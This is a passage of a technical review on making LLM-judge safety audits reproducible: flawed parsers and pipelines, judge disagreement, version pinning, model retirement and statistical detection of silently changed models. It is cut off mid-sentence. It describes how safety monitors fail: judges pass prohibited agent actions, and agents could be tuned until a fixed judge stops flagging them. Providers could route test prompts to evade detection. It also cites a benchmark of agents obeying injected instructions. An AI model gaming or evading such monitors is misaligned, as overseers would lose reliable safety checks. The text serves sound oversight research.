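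Some parsers replace an unreadable reply with a default verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* describes an experiment in which two judges debated which of two answers was better. If a reply in the first round did not parse, the software recorded a vote for answer A, and in later rounds it kept the previous verdict. Debate appeared to raise accuracy by up to 32 percentage points. But the researchers had not saved the raw replies or recorded which ones failed to parse, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate. In a safety audit, a parser that defaults to "safe" would record every malformed reply as a pass. The paper recommends reporting the parser's success rate and fallback rule and keeping the raw outputs.

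A judge model may also lack a suitable answer to choose from. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of AI agents by government institutes from several countries. Human annotators could mark a run "not applicable", for example when a technical failure made it impossible to assess, but the judge models could not. The institutes left these runs out when they calculated how often judges and humans disagreed. A laboratory that relied on the judges alone would have counted these runs as passes or fails.

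### Tool calls that never reached the judge

The software that prepares a trajectory for a judge can remove the action the judge has to assess. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, found this in a pipeline that asked judges whether individual agent steps were wrong. Agents often leave the message text empty and put the action in a separate field for tool calls. The pipeline copied only the message text, so 53 of the 60 steps under review appeared blank.

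Claude Opus 5 usually answered that it could not decide on the blank steps. GPT-5.6-luna flagged 20 of the 26 blank steps that humans had labeled wrong, but also 22 of the 27 that they had labeled correct. Nothing in its flags showed that the action was missing. When the researchers restored the tool calls, Opus flagged 20 of the 30 wrong steps, up from 2, and GPT-5.6-luna flagged 7 of the 30 correct steps, down from 23.

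The omission also distorted the study's main result, which concerned whether a judge flags more steps when it can see what happened afterwards. With the tool calls missing, Opus flagged 15 more wrong steps and 2 more correct ones when it could see the rest of the trajectory, a difference of 13. With the calls restored, the difference was 2.

The pipeline's own checks did not catch the fault. Each text still matched its *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, but a match shows only that the file has not changed since the hash was recorded. Two separately written checking programs also reported no problems. When the researchers planted errors, both programs accepted a tool result that had no matching tool call. One also compared a text's hash with a second hash of the same text, so that test could never fail.

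Xia and colleagues set four conditions for trusting a judge's input: the required content must survive the conversion to text, the checks must cover every requirement, a failed check must stop the process, and the judge must receive exactly the files that passed. A simple test of the first condition is to convert a message that contains one tool call and no text, then look for the tool's name and arguments in the result. The researchers built 19 faults into the pipeline, and three added controls stopped 18 of them before a stand-in for the judge read any file. The remaining fault was an outdated script that never ran. They developed these controls on a single pipeline, chosen because they already knew it was faulty, so the study does not show how common such faults are.

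The judge would have received the same blank steps on every run, so rerunning it would not have exposed the omission. A second laboratory with different software might well have found it.

### Different judges, different standards

If the second laboratory also changes the judge model, the amount of disagreement depends heavily on what the judge has to decide. Vishnubhotla and colleagues gave six judges the same English chatbot responses. The judges agreed fairly well about safety on topics such as violence and crime (alpha = 0.60). On advice in regulated fields such as finance, agreement was no better than chance (alpha = −0.04), although pairs of judges gave the same label 74% of the time. Much of the difference came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it. The other judges labelled most of the same responses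 safe.

Within the first group of topics, agreement also varied by criterion. Alpha was 0.90 for whether the chatbot had refused, which is visible in the text, and 0.03 for whether it had been culturally sensitive, which is open to interpretation. When the researchers read Gemini-2.5-Flash's explanations for the advice responses, they found that even this one judge interpreted the criterion differently in English and Hindi.

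Precise criteria can help, but the judge model still matters. *INFUSE* (2026) tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Under its rules, merely noticing or quoting such an instruction does not count as obeying it. Human annotators agreed well with each other (kappa 0.85), and a committee of judges matched their consensus more closely (0.92). GPT-4o-mini alone reached only 0.53 and missed 40% of the cases in which the annotators found that the agent had obeyed.

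A judge can also give very consistent verdicts while missing the violations that matter most. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran customer-service agents through 2,160 simulated conversations. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring, which checks the final state of the database, in only 56.2% of conversations. In 11 conversations that human annotators had examined, the agent made a change that company policy prohibited, such as cancelling a booking that could not be cancelled. The judge passed at least 10 of these 11, even when it had the policy document.

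Without the policy document, a stronger judge passed 6 of the 11. With the document, it failed all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly. Two laboratories using this judge could therefore reach opposite conclusions if only one included the document. A rule that compared whether a task called for a database change with whether one took place also caught all 11, but it needs an answer key for each task, which a company does not have for real customers.

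### Judges that keep to their own definition

Different organisations need different definitions of safety. A news organisation may need to allow descriptions of violence that a children's service would prohibit. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 judges would apply modified definitions to user requests. One modified policy classified every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classified any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a neutral question about where to find help.

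On a set of requests in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new policies, but they changed about 5%. When the researchers gave the judges no safety definition, accuracy under the standard policy changed by no more than about two percentage points. The judges apparently relied mainly on what they had learned about safety in training.

The judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it did not conflict with that training. When told that only mentions of ball sports were unsafe, most judges classified a set of sports-related texts correctly. But when the texts contained material normally considered harmful, which this policy allowed, the Claude models and one other general model misclassified 15% to 45% of them. Describing the task as sorting requests into "class 1" and "class 2", with no mention of safety, more than doubled the judges'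 response to the two modified policies.

Weng and colleagues found that changing the policy had much larger effects, but their strict and lenient versions included instructions on which way to decide when in doubt. A judge may become stricter or more lenient when instructed to and still be poor at applying one unusual rule. Alloula and colleagues redefined what counts as unsafe, but they tested single requests instead of agent trajectories.

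Agreement between two laboratories can be misleading. If their policies differ but the judge model applies a built-in definition of safety instead, they will get matching verdicts that follow neither policy. Each laboratory can check for this by including some trajectories that its policy treats differently from common practice.

### Ambiguous cases and faulty instruments

When two laboratories disagree about a trajectory, the case may be ambiguous or one judge may be wrong. To find out which, the laboratories should first compare the text that each judge received with the original record. If the texts are complete, several people should independently apply the same written policy to the case, without seeing the judges' verdicts.

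| Finding | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's text lacks an action that the record contains | Faulty conversion software | Correct it and judge all trajectories again |
| People agree, but the verdict changes with equivalent wording | Sensitivity to wording | Use another judge, or report results for several wordings |
| People agree, but the judge consistently differs | The judge applies another standard or misreads such cases | Test other judges and prompts on labelled cases |
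| People disagree under the same policy | An unclear policy or incomplete evidence | Clarify the policy or report the case as unresolved |

The human labels also need care. In the government institutes' exercise, annotators could refer to the judges' assessments, which may have biased their labels towards the judges' verdicts, whereas the *INFUSE* annotators could not see the judges' assessments. Combining human labels into a single answer can also hide real disagreement. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that this often makes judges appear to match or surpass people on contested items, although people did better overall in a fair comparison.

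Weng and colleagues' definition of a clear case has a similar weakness. A case is clear if it gets the same label under a strict and a lenient standard, but two people applying the same standard could still disagree about it. When annotators sorted cases into clear and ambiguous, their agreement was only moderately high, with a kappa of 0.64. Some of the flips that Weng and colleagues call unreasonable may therefore have occurred on cases that people would also dispute.

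Laboratories sometimes disagree because they chose to measure different things. Suppose an agent working on a harmless task finds a malicious instruction in a file and refuses to continue. Seah and colleagues' rules count this as a fail because the agent did not complete the task. A laboratory that asks only whether the agent caused harm would pass it. The two certificates would then mean different things, even if neither judge made a mistake.

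## Model updates and the limits of version pinning

Two laboratories that use the same policy, prompt and judge model can still get verdicts from different systems if they work a few months apart. Providers change the software behind a model's name, sometimes replace the model itself, and eventually withdraw it. *Version pinning* means calling a named snapshot and fixing all the settings so that the same model answers each time, but it prevents only some of these changes.

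### What can change behind one name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes changes to a model from changes to the system around it, such as the filters that screen requests. Pinning a version mainly fixes the model. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change.

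| What can change | Possible effect on a judge | Does a pinned snapshot fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Any verdict can change | Yes |
| Quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits | Larger rounding errors | Only if the provider counts the number format as part of the snapshot |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | The model receives the same record in different pieces | Usually, because the weights depend on it |
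| System prompt, if the provider adds its own | A stricter or more lenient judge | Outsiders cannot check |
| Safety classifiers, which screen requests and replies | A blocked request and no verdict | No |
| Routing, which decides where a request goes | A different configuration answers | No |
| Reasoning budget, the amount a model writes before it answers | A more or less careful reading | Only if the assessor can set it and the setting keeps its meaning |

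Safety classifiers are a particular problem for safety judges, because a trajectory may contain working malware or instructions for a crime. If the provider tightens a classifier, the classifier may block trajectories that the judge could process a month earlier, and these may well be the ones the assessor most needs to examine.

Anthropic says infrastructure updates usually have minor effects, but faults can do more damage. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on three bugs in 2025 that made Claude Sonnet 4 perform worse with no change to the API, the interface other software uses to call the model. Routing errors affected up to 16% of requests, and another bug put stray characters into replies.

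Chishti and colleagues also suspect a silent infrastructure change in their own tests, because Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every check one day and failed one the next. This evidence is weak because they used the chat website, where they could not control sampling, so random variation could explain a single failure.

An assessor can also lose a setting while the model stays available. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the temperature setting as removed from the API version of 21 October 2026. Earlier API versions still accept it for older models, but return an error for non-default temperatures with Claude 4.7 or later. Nobody can therefore use the newest Claude models to repeat the temperature-zero experiments described earlier, and an assessor who needs temperature zero with an older model has to pin an earlier API version as well as the model. Google also deprecated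 its temperature setting in July 2026.

Some providers return a code that helps users notice changes. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) introduced the *system fingerprint*, which comes with each reply. A new value means that OpenAI has changed its systems and that outputs may differ. Microsoft, which also serves OpenAI's models, cautions that replies can still vary when both the seed and the fingerprint match, so an unchanged value is less informative.

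### Aliases and names that look fixed

DeepSeek's *Change Log* shows how often the model behind an alias can change. The name `deepseek-chat` pointed to ten documented releases in nineteen months, from DeepSeek-V2-0517 in May 2024 to DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025. Two of the changes came a week apart, so an assessor who judged trajectories from 21 to 29 September 2025 would have used three different models without changing any code.

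These updates can change how many verdicts are usable as well as the verdicts themselves. In DeepSeek's internal test, the May 2024 release raised the share of replies that parsed as JSON from 78% to 85%.

Abraham and Bucknall define a *silent update* as a change that materially affects a system's behaviour without public disclosure. DeepSeek announced all ten releases, so they were not silent in that sense. But a script that calls the same model name every month will keep running after an announced update, and an assessor who doesn't read the change log will attribute any change in the verdicts to the agent.

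*LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software that uses language models, lists using a moving alias as a defect. Its example fix replaces `gpt-4o` with `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`. A date in the name is a useful sign of a pinned version for OpenAI's models, but other providers follow different naming conventions.

Anthropic's undated model name `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model. Starting with the next generation, undated names such as `claude-sonnet-4-6` each refer to a single snapshot. Researchers can easily miss this change. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) treats Claude Opus 4.7 as unpinned because its name has no date, although the weights behind that name do not change, according to Anthropic's documentation.

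Users can also make the opposite mistake and treat a name that can be redirected as a fixed version. DeepSeek put a retrained model behind the name `deepseek-v4-flash` on 31 July 2026 and redirected it to V4.1 Flash on 10 September. Google switches its "latest" aliases after two weeks' notice and says that stable names "usually don't change". It gives `gemini-3.5-flash` as an example of a stable name, but since 8 October 2026 it has sent requests for that name to `gemini-3.6-flash`. Google also redirected the name of Gemini 3.7 Flash, only eight weeks after that model became generally available.

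An assessor therefore has to look up what the provider promises for the exact model name in use. It also helps to store the model identifier with every verdict. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends the same for decisions in industrial control.

### The chain of custody

A safety report or certificate is informative about a deployed system only if that system is the one the assessor tested. A *chain of custody* is a checkable link between the tested system and the deployed one. Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders can establish this link. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on 29 questions about public documentation and standard API access. They also scored seven hosting services, such as Amazon's Bedrock, with four additional questions.

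| Property | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names contain a version or date | 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Documents a snapshot that users can pin | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the evaluated snapshot in its safety report | 1, partially |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 |
| Lets an outsider verify that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 |

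OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives detailed results for systems called `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, but it does not specify which snapshot produced them. API customers who call the snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07` therefore cannot tell from the report whether the results came from that snapshot.

Anthropic is the partial exception, because its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. But some results on dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. The highest result is a reasonable estimate of the worst case, but it may not describe the model that customers use.

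Even a named snapshot does not prove that the system in use is the one that was evaluated, because the provider itself supplies the model name returned with each reply. An outsider has no public way to confirm that the weights, system prompt and classifiers are the same, though statistical tests can sometimes reveal a change.

One researcher did all the scoring, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently. The totals ranged from 8 points out of 37 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, and a difference of a point or two may reflect the rater's judgement. The zeros in the table are more trustworthy, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples. The scores cover only public disclosure, so a provider with careful internal records could still score zero.

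It is technically possible to tie a version name to fixed contents. Replicate, a hosting service, identifies each deployed package by a hash of its contents and keeps older versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash and call the same package later. Users still have to trust Replicate to run the package they request, but the same hash cannot later refer to a different package, because changing the contents would change the hash.

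Of the seven hosts, only Together AI published the number format of its models. It serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq serves the same weights in an undisclosed format. Microsoft's Azure service by default applies a content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have. If the second laboratory calls the judge through another host, it may get different verdicts or blocked requests even though the model name is the same.

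### Permission to test

An assessor also needs the provider's permission to test a hosted judge. Abraham and Bucknall read the terms of service in 2026 and found that six of the nine providers restricted benchmarking or had broader clauses that could cover it. Cohere prohibited benchmarking explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restricted the use of their services for competing products.

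These are different kinds of restriction. An independent assessor who measures how often a judge misses violations is not obviously building a competing product, so the study's count of six is a cautious reading. The risk is greater for an assessor who also sells AI tools or publishes results that compare providers. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by auditors and academic researchers. Until one exists, an assessor should get written permission before choosing a judge whose performance the certificate must report.

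### When a pinned judge disappears

A separate problem is that nobody can rerun a pinned judge after the provider withdraws it. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older Gemini Pro snapshot, but the platform withdrew the older snapshot during the study. Providers are now also withdrawing the judges used in other experiments described earlier.

| Judge | Study | Status on the provider's own API in early December 2026 |
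|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ayyagari | Requests go to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ayyagari | Retired on 30 November |
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini | Yagubyan | Shutdown on 14 January 2027 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ayyagari; Weng and colleagues | Available, but the guaranteed period ended on 15 October |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ayyagari | Available until at least 17 February 2027 |

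Retirement dates can differ between platforms, and Ayyagari used Google Cloud. Amazon's Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it from its own API, so an assessor who loses access to a judge model on one platform may still find it on another.

Notice periods also vary. Anthropic gives at least 60 days. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, while preview models may get only about two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. It gave three months' notice for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots.

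How a provider handles requests after the deadline matters as much as the notice. Anthropic's API returns an error, so the assessor's software stops and someone investigates. Google's API may instead pass the request to another model. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of companies' announcements, it now does this with requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An assessor who reran Ayyagari's experiment through that API could get a complete set of verdicts from Gemini 3.8 Flash and mistake them for a failed replication.

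A provider can close a model to new customers while existing customers keep access. The original assessor can then still repeat a test, but an independent laboratory with a new account cannot. On 18 September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them. A developer had earlier complained about such a refusal in a forum post, *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, when Google's documentation still listed the model as available. Google also states that its cloud platform blocks new access one month before a model retires.

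Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models takes them away from researchers who need them for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. An assessor cannot count on either option for a certificate that lasts twelve months.

During the notice period, the assessor can run the old judge and its replacement on the same stored trajectories to measure how much stricter or more lenient the new judge is. This comparison does not help if someone disputes one of the old judge's verdicts a year later, because only the saved reply will remain.

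### Hosted snapshots and self-hosted judges

An assessor who runs a model with published weights on their own hardware can avoid its forced retirement. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that a known version of an open-weight model is fixed by definition for anyone with enough computing power to run it. It also argues that providers of closed models could reduce the problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and giving assurances that users can trust. Several providers now let users choose an exact version, and some keep old versions available for about a year. The scorecard found no provider that lets outsiders verify the system it serves.

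| | Hosted snapshot | Self-hosted open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The provider can change classifiers, routing and available settings | The assessor controls the whole system and can install batch-invariant software |
| Capability | Includes the leading commercial models | Limited to models with published weights |
| Cost | A fee for each token | Hardware and staff |
| Who can repeat the test | Customers the provider accepts, until retirement | Anyone with the files and suitable hardware |

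The text-to-SQL study used both kinds of judge. Its self-hosted judge, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, ran on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 54 gigabytes, so a second laboratory could repeat the test with one similar GPU. The published record includes the reply limit, the number of GPUs and the fact that the model was not quantized. But it lists the serving software only as "vLLM 0.6.x", and different releases may use different kernels. Open weights make an exact repetition possible only if the assessor also records all the hardware, software versions and settings used to run the model.

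Hosted judges are cheap for an audit of this size. A thousand trajectories of 10,000 words each are roughly 13 million tokens. At Gemini 4 Carbon's December 2026 prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, one pass with 500-token replies would cost about $63. Longer reasoning would raise the cost. A dedicated GPU makes more sense for an assessor who runs many audits or needs to keep confidential records in-house.

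Weighing capability against control is harder. The earlier results on repeatability and wording do not show which kind of judge catches more violations, so the assessor should compare their sensitivity and specificity on labelled cases. If an open model does about as well as a closed one, its permanence is a strong reason to choose it. If it misses many more violations, the assessor can use the closed model for the verdicts and also run the open one on the same trajectories, so that later reviewers have at least one result they can reproduce.

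An assessor who rents an open-weight model from a host gives up much of the control they would have if they ran it themselves. The host can choose the number format, update the serving software and withdraw the model, although the assessor can move to another host or download the weights.

### Two systems to pin

A certificate depends on both the agent and its monitor. The agent must stay the same for as long as the certificate applies, because otherwise the certificate describes a different system. The monitor must stay the same only when someone wants to repeat its verdicts or compare two agents by the same standard.

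Suppose an assessor runs an agent on the same tasks in March and September, and the judge returns 18 "unsafe" verdicts the first time and 30 the second. A change in the agent could explain the increase if the assessor pinned only the judge, while the judge may have become stricter if the assessor pinned only the agent. If neither was pinned, the two counts are hardly comparable, but running September's judge on March's stored trajectories would separate the two explanations.

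The agent's model can change without any action by the agent's developer. An agent that an assessor certified in September 2026 on `gemini-3.7-flash` has run on `gemini-3.8-flash` since 8 October, unless the developer has switched it to another model. The example certificate stops being valid when the developer changes the agent's model or tools. That wording should also cover changes by the provider.

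Changes in an agent can disable a monitor that has not changed. In September 2026, Google released a new version of Antigravity, an agent it runs for developers. The new version renamed the tool for creating files from `write_file` to `write_to_file`, and edits began to replace selected lines instead of the whole file. A monitor that selected steps for review by searching for `write_file` would find none in the new records, so its judge would never see the agent's changes to files.

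### The case against permanent pinning

As agents gain tools and take on longer tasks, a judge that reliably recognised the violations of 2025 may miss new kinds of failure, such as a harmful sequence of actions by a later agent. Its verdicts would still be comparable from year to year, but it would miss a growing share of the violations. In Im's customer-service experiment, a stronger judge caught some prohibited changes that the original judge had passed.

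Keeping a judge fixed also makes it easier to optimise against. Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers may optimise for a known set of test prompts while their systems change in other ways. Similarly, a developer could adjust an agent until a particular judge no longer flags it, without making the agent safer.

Automatic updates are also risky, because a model that is better overall can be worse at a particular task. Chishti and colleagues gave seven Claude models 25 programming prompts and found that several newer ones returned empty output on a formatting task that the older Haiku 3.5 completed. They propose that an organisation test each new version against its own requirements before adopting it. The tests cover each type of risk separately, so that an improvement in one area cannot hide a decline in another.

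A replacement safety judge could be required to catch at least as many labelled violations of each kind as the old judge, and to raise no more than a set number of false alarms. Chishti and colleagues chose their own thresholds by intuition and leave open how to set them when results vary between runs. The labelled cases also need regular additions from recent incidents, because a two-year-old set would favour the judge that already handles it well. Once a replacement passes, the assessor can use it for new certificates and keep the old judge, while it remains available, for disputes about existing ones.

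## Detecting a changed model from outside

Pinning a judge's version does not rule out unannounced changes, so an assessor can look for them by sending the same prompts on two dates and comparing the replies. Replies vary between runs even if the model has not changed, so one different reply proves little. The assessor has to decide whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

### A test for two sets of replies

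Statisticians call this a two-sample problem. The earlier replies come from a distribution $P$ and today's from a distribution $Q$, and the assessor tests the hypothesis that $P = Q$. The assessor first chooses a test statistic, a number that grows as the two sets of replies become less alike. A permutation test then determines how large the statistic must be to indicate a change. It pools all the replies, splits them at random into two new sets, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this many times. If nothing has changed, it doesn't matter which replies are labelled as earlier, so the real statistic should be similar to the shuffled ones. The *p-value* is the share of shuffles that give a statistic at least as large as the real one. The assessor reports a change if the p-value falls below a level chosen in advance, often 5%. The test's *power* is its probability of detecting a real change.

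Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set the problem out in this form for language models. Their standard test uses 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collects an average of ten replies per prompt from each side at temperature 1. Each reply has up to 50 tokens. To compare two replies to the same prompt, they count the positions at which the tokens match. The statistic is

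$$\text{average match within } P + \text{average match within } Q - 2 \times \text{average match between } P \text{ and } Q.$$

If replies from the same date match at 12 positions on average, and replies from different dates match at only 9, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6 (the real test rescales the counts). The statistic should be close to zero if replies from both dates have the same distribution.

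In simulations, the test had a median power of 77% against models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, using the published weights as the reference. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights, and no audit cost more than a dollar. One provider's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

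### Tracking the probabilities of one token

At a dollar per audit, hourly monitoring of many endpoints is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the cost by using *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. Some providers return these for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Log probabilities contain much more information than the chosen token alone because they also show how likely the alternatives were.

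The prompt is the single letter "x", and the model returns one token. Rounding and server load make the log probabilities fluctuate, so the method averages each token's value over several requests. With $n$ different tokens and averages $\bar a_i$ on the two dates, the statistic is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\bar a_i^{\text{ old}} - \bar a_i^{\text{ new}}\bigr|.$$

A permutation test again gives the p-value. To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models, with changes as small as one step of further training. An altered model gave a larger statistic than an unaltered one about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for Model Equality Testing.

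They also monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Here they could not know when a model had really changed, so they set a strict rule. They compared each day's 24 responses with the previous day's and reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This produced 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

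Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. This is partly because most of the endpoints served open models. If the endpoints of OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure count as closed, open models had about 1.1 suspected changes per endpoint per year and closed models had about 0.3. The closed rate is based on only three changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

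The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Neither answer confirmed or ruled out a particular change.

The daily comparison could miss a gradual change, because each day's responses might differ only slightly from those of the day before. To check whether a certificate's judge is still the same, an assessor should compare new responses with a reference set from the day of certification.

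### When the provider hides the probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, returned log probabilities. A provider can also obstruct the method by refusing requests for very short replies. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter.

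Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a substitute that needs only the text of the reply. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the reply. At low temperatures, even a small change to the model can greatly shift the probabilities of these tokens. Suppose two tokens have equal logits and an update raises one by 0.05. Their probabilities move from 50–50 to about 51–49 at temperature 1, and to about 99–1 at temperature 0.01.

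The assessor finds border inputs by trial and error:

1. Send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep those that give more than one answer.
2. Send five of the kept prompts 50 times each, and record the share of each answer as the reference.
3. At each later check, send the five prompts three times each and compare the shares.

The statistic is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's old and new shares. If a prompt used to give two answers equally often and now gives only one, the distance is 0.5. Even without a change, three requests to such a prompt would all return the same answer a quarter of the time, so the method averages the distance over the five prompts. In live monitoring, the researchers also required the average to stay below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days.

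Researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight changes. One matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion.

| Method | Requests per hour | Cost per year at GPT-4.1 prices | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 25 | $146 | Replies of about 50 tokens |
| Log-probability tracking | 1 | $0.14 | Log probabilities |
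| Border inputs | 15 | $2.20 | A visible first token, low temperature |

Border inputs work poorly with many current judges. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible. The newest Claude models also reject non-default temperatures. If a provider installed batch-invariant software, identical requests at temperature zero would always give the same token, so the assessor would have to search at a slightly higher temperature.

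A test that samples at ordinary temperatures avoids these problems. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. Five such questions and 250 requests were usually enough to tell 16 models apart, including recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, and cost less than five cents. However, the test is designed to catch one model being substituted for another, which is usually a much larger change than an update to a single model.

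### False alarms and deliberate evasion

An hourly test at the 5% level would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed, which is one reason for the 12-standard-deviation rule. Numerical noise is another difficulty, because it can change whenever a provider sends requests to a different kind of GPU.

In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) monitored the open model Kimi K2 at several hosts. At one host, nearly every check in November 2025 indicated a change, while the developer's own endpoint showed none. A third host, Parasail, also triggered an alarm and confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. The alarm was correct because the system had changed, though the model was presumably the same.

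Providers' own identifiers are even noisier. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of OpenAI's system fingerprints over two months, always with the same prompt and settings. The pinned snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` returned 129 different values, and the most common appeared in only 10% of replies. Log-probability tracking had found no change in that snapshot in the second half of 2025. The periods differ, but the fingerprint often seems to change without a noticeable change in the outputs.

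All these tests assume that the provider is not trying to defeat them. A provider could recognise a request consisting of the letter "x" and send it to the old model. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore regard outside tests as a way to detect unintended changes, and say that proving which model is running is much harder if the provider is determined to hide it. Hardware or cryptographic methods could prove it, but only with the provider's cooperation.

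### Changed outputs and changed verdicts

An assessor mainly wants to know whether the judge still gives the same verdicts, and a change in its outputs is only weak evidence that it doesn't. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens differed, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on a programming test, their distance measure explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. Even a new model may judge about as well as the old one. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, successive releases of MiniMax differed in accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points, and none of the nine comparisons was statistically significant.

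Failing to detect a change is also inconclusive. The prompt "x" will not trigger a safety classifier that blocks trajectories containing malware, and it cannot show whether the model now processes long records less thoroughly. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could shorten replies at busy times without affecting the first token.

A judge can also fail on one kind of material and work on another. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score research proposals. After the minor update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its replies still parsed and its explanations still discussed each proposal, so a quick look would not have revealed the fault. On code reviews, version 3.2 still distinguished good work from bad.

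One improvement is to test the behaviour that matters and ignore small shifts. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) does this for toxicity. The auditor sets a tolerance, such as the difference caused by changing only the sampling settings, and the test responds only to larger shifts. For a safety judge, the behaviour that matters is how it classifies trajectories.

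### Retesting on an anchor set

An *anchor set* is a fixed collection of trajectories with trusted labels. The assessor periodically reruns the judge on this set. Since the trajectories never change, a change in the agent cannot affect the result.

A monitor with too few anchors may miss a change in the judge or wrongly attribute it to the chatbot. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a service that monitors a chatbot with a judge and mixes anchors into the stream. Switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash made it more lenient by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchors and one anchor check per 20 items, the monitor detected the switch in 7% of runs. With 200 anchors and a check every five items, it detected 100% of switches on one dataset and 83% on another. In a test with a larger, artificial shift, the monitor with the smaller set attributed the shift to the chatbot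 in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, needed fewer items. Rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of five version changes, and detecting the smallest took about 100. But those judges scored on a long scale. A "safe" or "unsafe" verdict contains less information, so an assessor needs more trajectories.

### The size of the anchor set

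Suppose the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.80, so that it misses twice as many violations. The assessor wants an 80% chance of noticing this with a test at the 5% level. If the assessor uses different unsafe trajectories on the two dates, each test needs

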